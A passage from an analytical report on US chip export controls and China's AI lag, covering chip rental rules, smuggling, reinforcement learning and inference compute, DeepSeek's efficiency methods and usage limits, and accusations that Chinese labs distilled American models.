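The rule does by regulation much of what Congress has been trying to do by law. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill becomes law only if the Senate also passes it and the president signs it.

The bill would still matter now that the rule exists. The bureau had said for years that its export powers didn't cover renting, and the new rule gets around this by controlling where chips go and what they are for. A law that explicitly covered remote access would be harder to challenge in court, and harder to reverse than an interim rule, which the administration can rewrite itself. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and its threshold is an obvious target for lobbying by data-centre operators.

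A separate proposal to curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location after export. IFP cited the bill as an example of the enforcement needed for its no-smuggling scenario. Location checks would help most with chips sold after the law took effect, so the hundreds of thousands already in China would keep working.

### Which route matters most

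Renting matters most for models released in 2027, while smuggling and licensed sales matter more for later ones. The lag formula seems to contradict the claim about renting, since it predicts that losing every rented chip would add only about one month to China's lag. Ending all smuggling would raise the American advantage in new chips from about 11 times to 31 times, which would add about three months to the lag if it lasted long enough for total chip stocks to reach the same ratio. Allowing H200 sales on the scale of IFP's smaller unlimited scenario would cut the advantage to about 4 times and shorten the lag by roughly three months.

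But those larger effects would take years, because each year's chips are only part of the total stock. The rule on renting affects chips already in use. A national average also understates the rule's effect on companies like Moonshot. How far open models lag depends on the best few developers, so their losses matter more than the national total.

The routes also partly replace one another. IFP assumes that Chinese companies would not need to smuggle Blackwells if they could legally buy B30As. By the same logic, a company that loses its rented chips will offer more for smuggled ones and press Beijing to let in more H200s. Closing one route therefore reduces the supply of chips by less than that route provided, unless the others close too.

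The first signs of whether the rule works should come from the rental market. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both are consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a 7% fall is small, and new supply could also cause it. It would be much better evidence if prices outside China kept falling after the February deadline while rents for Nvidia chips inside China rose.

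Release dates will take longer to interpret. At its usual pace, Moonshot would follow Kimi K3 with another major model around January 2027. A release that month would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before the deadline. A delay until July or later would be consistent with Moonshot's own warning. The second model after K3, due around the middle of 2027 at the usual pace, would be a better test of whether Moonshot can keep up.

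If that model arrives on time and close to the frontier, and Moonshot trained it on rented or smuggled Blackwells, enforcement will have failed. If Moonshot trained it on Huawei's chips instead, the rule will have cut off the supply as intended without making Chinese open models fall further behind.

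## Whether reinforcement learning and inference make compute matter more

In 2024, DeepSeek still used almost all of a model's training compute for pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for inference by models that reason at length before they answer. Both changes could extend the American lead in AI models, because the United States has an advantage in chips. But they also create more uses for chips that are poor at pre-training, including some that Chinese companies can get more easily.

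### The three steps of reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model usually makes several attempts at every task in a batch. A grader scores the attempts, for instance by running the code the model wrote. The training software then updates the model's parameters and copies them to the chips that generate attempts. Most current methods compare attempts at the same task, so when all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, even though they used compute.

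Generating attempts is slow because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. During the update, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process its tokens together. The update needs about three times as many calculations per token, but it uses much more of the chip's processing speed. *Ban the H20* estimates that chips use about 10% of their processing speed when generating text and 30–50% when training. On those figures, generating a token takes 1 to 1.7 times as much chip time as training on it.

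Long tasks raise the share of time spent on generation. Suppose a developer has a model attempt 32 tasks 16 times each, running all 512 attempts in parallel. Each attempt grows by 50 tokens a second, the update processes 40,000 tokens a second, and scoring and copying take 20 seconds.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Longest attempt | 2,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
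| Generating | 40 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Updating | 13 seconds | 128 seconds |
| Scoring and copying | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Share spent generating | 55% | 87% |

The example's numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in real training. If the update has to wait for every attempt to finish, generation time depends on the longest attempt, while update time depends on the average length. *Libra* (2026) reports that when a 14-billion-parameter model trained on programming tasks, the longest 10% of attempts took more than half of the generation time. The average attempt on its benchmark also grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens during training, and generation gradually came to take longer than the update.

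Estimates of the share of reinforcement learning time spent generating responses vary widely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from 70% to over 90%, but reports 49–58% in its own tests, which used shorter responses. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports 54% for generation, 23% for updating the model and 15% for starting the simulated computers in which the model worked.

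Training therefore increasingly resembles inference and uses much of the same software. Developers can spend less time waiting for the slowest attempts by starting an update before they finish, though those attempts then come from an older version of the model. The balance could also shift somewhat from generating attempts back to updating the model, because some newer methods cut each attempt into many overlapping training samples. *psRL* (2026) argues that speeding up generation is no longer enough for these methods.

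### Growth relative to pre-training

| Model | Date | Compute after pre-training, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training and only 5,000 for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the compute used to train the R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, at 100,000 chip-hours. They report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

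The figure for Grok 4 is less certain. It comes from a chart xAI showed at the model's launch, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level.

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek's report on the model, lists too little compute after pre-training as one of three reasons open models struggled with hard tasks. DeepSeek also judged that the gap to closed models seemed to be widening. It had some reason to stress the problem, since it was presenting a model meant to correct it. But the claim about compute identifies the stage of training that suffered, which makes it more specific than most complaints about chips.

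Chinese companies have kept expanding reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not give its share of training compute, but describes training more than ten specialist models and merging their skills into one. A single DeepSeek cluster can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for such work. Gao and colleagues report that Alibaba trained a model for its coding product Qoder on more than 3,000 chips for a week, or about 500,000 chip-hours. That is five times the figure for R1-Zero, although the chips may not be comparable.

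### What bigger runs buy

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how scores rise with reinforcement learning. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the paper's best method. At that value, a run achieves 50% of the possible gain with compute M, 80% with twice as much, and 94% with four times as much. The next doubling adds only four percentage points.

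The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run, which trained an eight-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer attempts raised it too. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Companies with enough chips to pre-train larger models may therefore also get more from reinforcement learning.

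Most runs may never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, fits the observed range about as well. At least in mathematics, its predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute already used, which is much less than a tenfold difference between countries.

Diminishing returns don't necessarily shorten the lag. Under the simpler rule, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute always trails by the same number of points. The time it takes to gain those points depends, as in the lag formula, on how fast compute and methods improve.

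Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning compute brings poor returns. He reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that 10,000 times more of it raises scores on a hard mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. He thinks the early increases were worthwhile only because reinforcement learning started out using so little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two use the same amount, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

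Reinforcement learning could help companies behind the frontier for a while. A company that uses 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training can increase its reinforcement learning tenfold by using 1.8 times as much compute in total. If Chinese companies are still near DeepSeek's 2025 level and American ones already use equal amounts for the two stages, each further gain from reinforcement learning requires a proportionally smaller increase in total compute for the Chinese companies. They would lose this advantage once they also used equal amounts for both.

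Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on Ord's 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original charts and Ord's estimate uses few data points. Performance also rises more than twice as steeply with compute under Khatri and colleagues' method as under the one DeepSeek used for R1, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's runs. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms and more varied tasks have raised the returns to compute since o3.

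### More computation per answer

The evidence is better for inference. Ord finds that on many reasoning tests, giving a model 100 times as much compute per answer raises its score from about 20% to 80%. He estimates that tripling inference compute improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without reasoning, 34.5% with high reasoning effort and 37.7% with maximum effort. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. The extra effort helped most on problems the model usually failed. DeepSeek trained the modes differently, so inference doesn't account for the whole difference.

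A lab that is behind can make up for weaker training by having its model write longer answers. On one test of olympiad mathematics, a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 that reasons for longer scored 84.5%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 83.3%, but it used 45,000 tokens per answer while Gemini used 18,000. The two models had almost the same rating in programming contests, where DeepSeek's used 77,000 tokens and Google's used 22,000. DeepSeek lists this inefficiency among its model's limitations.

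By Ord's rule, a tenfold difference in reinforcement learning would produce this threefold difference in tokens. The match could be a coincidence, since the models also differ in size and pre-training. But it suggests that a chip shortage may make a Chinese model's best answers more expensive without making them much worse. A company short of chips could then reach a high score on a benchmark and still be unable to offer that quality to many customers.

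The handicap may not last long for any given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. At Epoch's estimated rate, a company that pays three times as much as its rivals reaches their present costs in six to eight months, though its rivals will also have advanced by then.

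### AI agents as researchers

Compute could also provide research labour, because AI agents need inference compute to develop ideas and training compute to test them. Somala argues that even a small early lead in inference could compound this way. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research nearly twice as fast is a modest version of the claim.

Parrack adds that the US advantage could be larger outside research. If China used half of its chips for research, the United States, with nine times China's compute, could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much compute as China for other uses.

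Google DeepMind gave conflicting accounts in autumn 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its own progress. Decrypt reported in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the company had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview reported by The News International in November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

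Both accounts could be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI help could be important and still only keep progress steady. But neither account measures how much faster a company would progress with more chips. The October report attributed an unusually high score for Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. This supports the general case for compute more than the case based on AI researchers.

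### Tasks and graders

More chips help reinforcement learning only if the developer has suitable tasks. If a model always fails a task or always solves it, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Repeating old tasks also has limits. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that two small models trained on a set of mathematics problems made about 80% of their final improvement in the first pass through the set.

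DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks, including tasks in more than 1,800 artificial environments for jobs such as planning a trip. It used an earlier version of the model to turn real software bugs into exercises, install the necessary programs and check that the known fix worked. It also trained V4 to grade its own attempts at tasks with no simple test of success, using only a small number of human judgements.

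These methods partly replace the shortage of tasks with a shortage of compute, because models generate and check the exercises. They work less well where only an expert can judge an answer, and Liang told investors that such data were expensive in China too. Some delays have nothing to do with AI chips. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a round of training took 366 seconds on average when the simulated computers worked and 513 seconds when some failed. In Alibaba's production runs, such failures occurred in about one round in ten.

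### Weaker chips and scattered sites

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H800's processing speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, which helps most when a model generates long answers. Somala calculates that the H20 can generate up to 20% more tokens per second than an H100.

Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, during reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-parameter model.

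| Type of task | Faster chips | Time taken, compared with the other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, few turns and long reasoning | H20 | 49–79% |
| Game, many turns | H800 | As little as 53% |

The six H20s had 3.6 times the total bandwidth of the two H800s but less than half their processing speed. In mathematics, the model spent most of its time generating text, for which bandwidth matters more. Processing speed mattered more in the game because the model had to read a growing history at every turn, and a chip can process existing text in parallel.

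Training agents on long tasks weakens the argument that newer kinds of training favour Chinese companies. Software tasks often take 30–50 turns, and *QwenGyre* (2026) describes training agents on tasks with hundreds of successive interactions. If developers move towards such work, they will again need chips with high processing speed, which the export controls restrict most tightly. The H20's advantage is clearest for the long, uninterrupted reasoning that drove progress in 2025.

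Being able to use scattered data centres for reinforcement learning is a more lasting advantage. Pre-training usually needs thousands of closely connected chips, but in reinforcement learning a chip can generate an attempt at one task without waiting for chips working on others. Gao and colleagues updated the model on H800s and generated some of the attempts on H20s in a separate cluster. Sending the new parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model between the clusters took 30 seconds over an ordinary connection and 9 seconds over a faster one. At the slower speed, sending a model of Kimi K3's size would take more than 20 minutes, assuming one byte per parameter, so connection speed matters more for the largest models.

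Huawei's chips can also do some of this work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. That makes Chinese chips more useful than their record in pre-training suggests, but it doesn't show that they are as fast or as cheap as Nvidia's for the same job.

Older chips also remain useful for inference longer than for training. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old can deliver 60–70% of the current generation's performance. New export controls would therefore reduce China's capacity for inference more slowly than its capacity to pre-train frontier models.

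### DeepSeek's limits on free users

Developers can use inference chips for reinforcement learning, so customers and researchers compete for them. DeepSeek's scheduling system can interrupt any job on its cluster when a more important one needs the chips, and it saves unfinished attempts so that they can continue later. *ROSE* (2026) goes further and proposes generating training attempts on the same chips that serve users. Such systems make use of idle chips when demand is low, but they can't add capacity when demand is high all day.

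DeepSeek reached that point in November 2026. Users began reporting restrictions on 15 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Washington announced its rule on rented chips a day later, so the rule probably didn't cause the restrictions.

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people hit a daily limit after less than two hours. DeepSeek cut the maximum length of an input to about 40,000 characters. It also stopped supporting long conversations after seven days of inactivity, and in some cases after 72 hours. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat.

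The limits applied only to the free app and website. Developers who pay by use had separate terms, according to Yicai's Chinese-language report, so DeepSeek was protecting its paid service. Weekly use of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion two months later.

If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, as V4 Flash does, then by a rough calculation, processing 59.2 trillion tokens takes almost half as many operations as all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. DeepSeek itself used less compute than this, because services reuse text they have already processed and other companies also host the model. But serving one popular model can evidently use as much compute in a few weeks as a large training run.

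It's unclear how much research DeepSeek gave up. The company explained the limits only in the notices that users saw, and poor planning may have contributed to them. Its services had at least five disruptions between the start of October and mid-November, one lasting five hours. Yicai also cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and investors expect most of it to go into computing infrastructure. The money would ease the shortage only if DeepSeek can find chips to buy.

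Other companies have had similar problems. DeepSeek left some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank in its V4 report because those services were too busy to answer its queries. It also left GPT-5.4 out of its tests of very long documents because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the queries. American companies have far more chips but also far more customers, so the shortage hurts Chinese research more only if Chinese companies have to use a larger share of their compute to serve customers.

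### Which effect has the most support

The effect with the strongest evidence is that scarce chips limit how much inference a Chinese company can run. Models repeatedly score higher on tests when they use more computation per answer, DeepSeek's models have needed more tokens than Google's for similar results, and DeepSeek has restricted its free service because it lacked compute. Larger reinforcement learning runs probably also favour companies with more chips, but the published curves cover too small a range to estimate how many months of lead the larger runs give. The evidence that AI researchers turn extra compute into a growing lead is even weaker.

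The most useful measurement would be the compute that open and closed models need to reach the same score on private tests. It should account for both model size and the number of tokens, and testers should repeat it with each major release. In DeepSeek's own comparison from 2025, its model used about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro for similar scores. If that ratio rises in 2027, or if Chinese models can't match the score however long their answers are, the American advantage in compute is becoming more valuable. If the ratio falls while Chinese companies are still short of chips, better methods or other sources of training data are making up for the shortage.

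## Whether more efficient algorithms can make up for fewer chips

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. In the company's own tests, the V4.1 Flash base model (the model after pre-training only) roughly matched that of V4 Pro, the flagship from April. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. That gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4 Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek therefore more than halved the pre-training compute needed for similar performance in five months, a rate of about a sevenfold reduction a year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the result to better training data as well as a better design.

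DeepSeek could reach its old level much more cheaply, but the best closed models were improving too. In October, V4.1 Flash still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 26 points on Artificial Analysis' index.

### How DeepSeek cuts costs

DeepSeek saves compute in training by using only part of the model for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. If V3 used all its parameters, it would need 18 times as much compute per token. It would also perform better, so the saving at equal performance is much smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about twofold, based on earlier research.

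Attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text, also takes a lot of computation and memory. The model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token in fast memory, and a long document can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version of these numbers and rebuilds the rest from it. Later DeepSeek models also use sparse attention, in which a quick scan picks out the most relevant earlier text and the model skips most of the rest. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the stored numbers. V4.1 Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take up 0.9 gigabytes. The design of DeepSeek's first model would need about 390 gigabytes, 437 times as much.

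DeepSeek also uses less precise numbers. It did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, and it stores each weight in V4's experts in 4 bits. Lower precision saves memory on any chip, but it speeds up calculation only on chips designed for it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that existing hardware runs the model's mixed 4-bit and 8-bit operations no faster than 8-bit ones.

### What V3's $5.6 million covered

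DeepSeek's best-known cost figure is $5.576 million for training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates this by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

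This figure is the rental price of 2,048 chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times that figure.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because servers last for years and do other work. Chip-hours give a fairer comparison. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which could supply 438 million chip-hours in a year. V3's training would have used 0.6% of that, or 3% if DeepSeek had only 10,000 chips. Epoch AI found a similar but weaker pattern in the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public.

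### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.4

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs like models with two to three trillion. The model is "looped": it runs a group of 28 layers twice for each token, and the second pass refines the results of the first. Z.ai made it by adapting GLM-5. The company believes that looped models trained from scratch do worse than ordinary ones given the same compute.

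The published evidence comes from a test model with 30 billion parameters. *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article written by the French site's AI agents, reports that adding the loop took Z.ai about 10% more training compute. Scores rose from 19% to 30% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, from 48% to 56% on GPQA Diamond, and from 72% to 75% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Those are big gains for so little compute, but they don't show that a loop would help a model 25 times larger as much as tripling its size would. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) notes that Z.ai released no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself.

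There is little independent evidence. Willison asked GLM-5.4 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the picture was about as good as GLM-5.3's, but one informal drawing test can't settle a claim about general performance. Running GLM-5.4 and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on the same private tests would be a better check.

Even if Z.ai is right, the loop saves memory but not computation, because the second pass adds operations for every token. That could suit Chinese companies, since Huawei has a worse shortage of memory than of processors. But Z.ai is still pursuing large models. According to The Business Times, it designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters.

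### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient methods. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. By 2021 almost anyone could afford to train that classifier, but a developer with $1,000 could train a better one.

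People who cite DeepSeek's low costs as proof that chips matter less are relying on the access effect. The usual reply is that American companies can apply the same methods to more chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a passage quoted by CSIS that companies put all their efficiency gains into "training smarter models". Z.ai did something similar when it adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5, which has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, according to the model's page, *GLM-5*.

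The leader benefits less from the performance effect when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is hardly more useful and followers can catch up. The same happens on public benchmarks where every leading model scores above 90%. But Pilz and colleagues note that a small lead can still be very valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading.

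### Whether larger developers gain more

The performance effect would favour the United States even more if new methods worked better at larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if progress doesn't depend on scale, a new method adds the same capability whatever the training budget, but if it does, developers with larger budgets can gain more.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested made it only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of language model. Adding published estimates for other methods raised the total gain to about 76 times.

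They then compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind most current language models, at several sizes. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

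In Gundlach and colleagues' projection, the advantage of modern models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while training compute grows about fourfold, so ten times the compute goes with 2.2 times the advantage. As a rough estimate, if an equally important new design appeared today, a Chinese company with a tenth of the compute would get less than half the benefit. By the lag formula, that would add about two and a half months to its lag. The extra lag would be temporary, because the company would eventually be catching up with American models that already used the new design.

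There are reasons not to rely heavily on this estimate. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and nearly all of the effect comes from two historical changes. The four later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues removed together, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, helped about equally at every size they tested. Most of DeepSeek's techniques are probably more like these improvements than like the invention of the Transformer, though the team didn't test mixture-of-experts models.

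Only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is far below other measures, such as the roughly threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*. If Chinese companies had benefited only from the 9%, the formula would give a lag of 16 months for a tenfold disadvantage. That is longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models since 2023, so they must be gaining much more than 9% a year from new methods.

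Research on more recent models gives stronger evidence that the leader has the advantage. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, but Microsoft, which made mostly small models, got about 60 times as much.

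The 80–90% figure may be too high. Mertens and colleagues use Llama 2 as the best model of the first period, although GPT-4 was already available and much better. Starting from a weaker model overstates how much compute grew at the frontier. The data also end before most reasoning models came out.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales and considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to use it. In that case, a company short of chips would gain nothing from its rivals' newest methods. But progress may have favoured large scales partly because researchers' budgets were growing and they looked for methods that suited them. A company that can't get more chips has more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

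### Whether finding new methods takes large experiments

Developers who rely on small experiments can miss a good method or choose a bad one. In 2020, OpenAI researchers studied how to divide extra compute between larger models and more training data. They recommended too little data, partly because their test models were small. Google DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022. The two recommendations give similar results in small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction saved nearly three-quarters of the compute at the scale of 2023 models.

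DeepSeek had a similar problem with a technique that gives a model more ways to pass information between layers. The technique worked, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so the company had to redesign the technique for V4. A developer without enough chips to test for such problems might give up on a good idea or discover the problem halfway through an expensive run.

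On the other hand, researchers first tested many important ideas at small scale. For many of the methods they tested, Gundlach and colleagues used only slightly less compute than the researchers who first explored them. CSIS concludes that some of DeepSeek's innovations were new, although American companies had already discovered others and kept them secret. A chip shortage therefore seems to limit how many ideas a company can test at full scale more than how many it can come up with.

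### When efficiency shortens the lag

Efficiency shortens the lag most when the follower has a method that the leader lacks. Take a tenfold compute disadvantage, which gives a lag of seven months at current growth rates, and a new method that halves the compute needed:

- If both sides adopt it at once, the lag stays at seven months.
- If only the follower has it, the lag falls to about five months.
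- If only the leader has it, the lag rises to about nine months.

Secrecy currently favours American companies. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek still publishes long technical reports, and Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of compute can copy those with less, especially when the smaller companies' models are open. Chinese companies have to wait for American methods to leak, hire people who know them, or rediscover them.

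If DeepSeek stopped publishing, it could keep its advantages longer. But other Chinese developers would also lose access to its new methods. Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 and would otherwise have had to develop its own. Some methods would spread anyway. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released its own looped model three days before GLM-5.4, and researchers had proposed the basic idea in 2018. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that private methods can slow followers down a lot, but that followers eventually catch up if some progress is shared.

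A published method can also shorten the lag if it solves a problem that mainly affects the follower. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800 chips, which had slow links between them. It arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while data moved between them, which almost eliminated the time they spent waiting. A company with faster links had less waiting to eliminate, so it gained less from copying the method.

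Training data may be the easiest advantage to keep private. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash's post-training used no new algorithms and that all the important changes were in how it produced data and practice tasks. An American company can read about those changes and download the weights, but it can't download the training data.

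## Training on the outputs of American models

A developer can get something similar to another company's training data by paying to use that company's model, giving it thousands of tasks and training on the answers. Chinese developers have reportedly done this on a large scale with American models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made this harder, and researchers at DeepSeek reportedly estimated that losing access to these answers completely could widen the gap to nine months.

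The industry calls the practice distillation, though Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate. Strictly, distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities for every possible next token, but customers of a closed model normally see only the text it writes.

### What a model can learn from another's answers

Distillation mainly saves a developer from searching for good answers. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to find one success. A stronger model might solve the task on its first attempt. The saving can be larger for agents, because the transcript of a long job contains every command the stronger model ran and every error it corrected. A stronger model can also grade answers, which replaces some of the expert labelling that Liang told investors was expensive. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the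 investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes distillation as turning costly discovery into "a cheaper learning problem".

The student, as developers call the model that learns from the answers, still has to be good to begin with. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics, AIME and the easier MATH, and on the science test GPQA:

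| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model trained on R1's outputs kept most of R1's ability on MATH but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. A company that can't pre-train a large model therefore can't make up for that just by collecting better answers to train on.

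A company with few chips may still be able to start from someone else's model. The newsletter writer aiproem writes in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* that, according to people in the industry, DeepSeek publishes a base model near the frontier and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap in post-training. This is hearsay, but it would explain how companies with few chips stay close to the frontier.

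Distilled skills also tend to be narrow. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Reasoning well in many settings usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can make that stage cheaper, but the developer still needs chips and practice tasks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons.

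### Accusations and Chinese responses

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. It accepts that distillation is a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models, but its terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude.

| Anthropic's accusation | Alleged users | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
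| September 2026 | Five campaigns, including Alibaba and one linked to Moonshot | Nearly 200 million, of which Alibaba 151 million |

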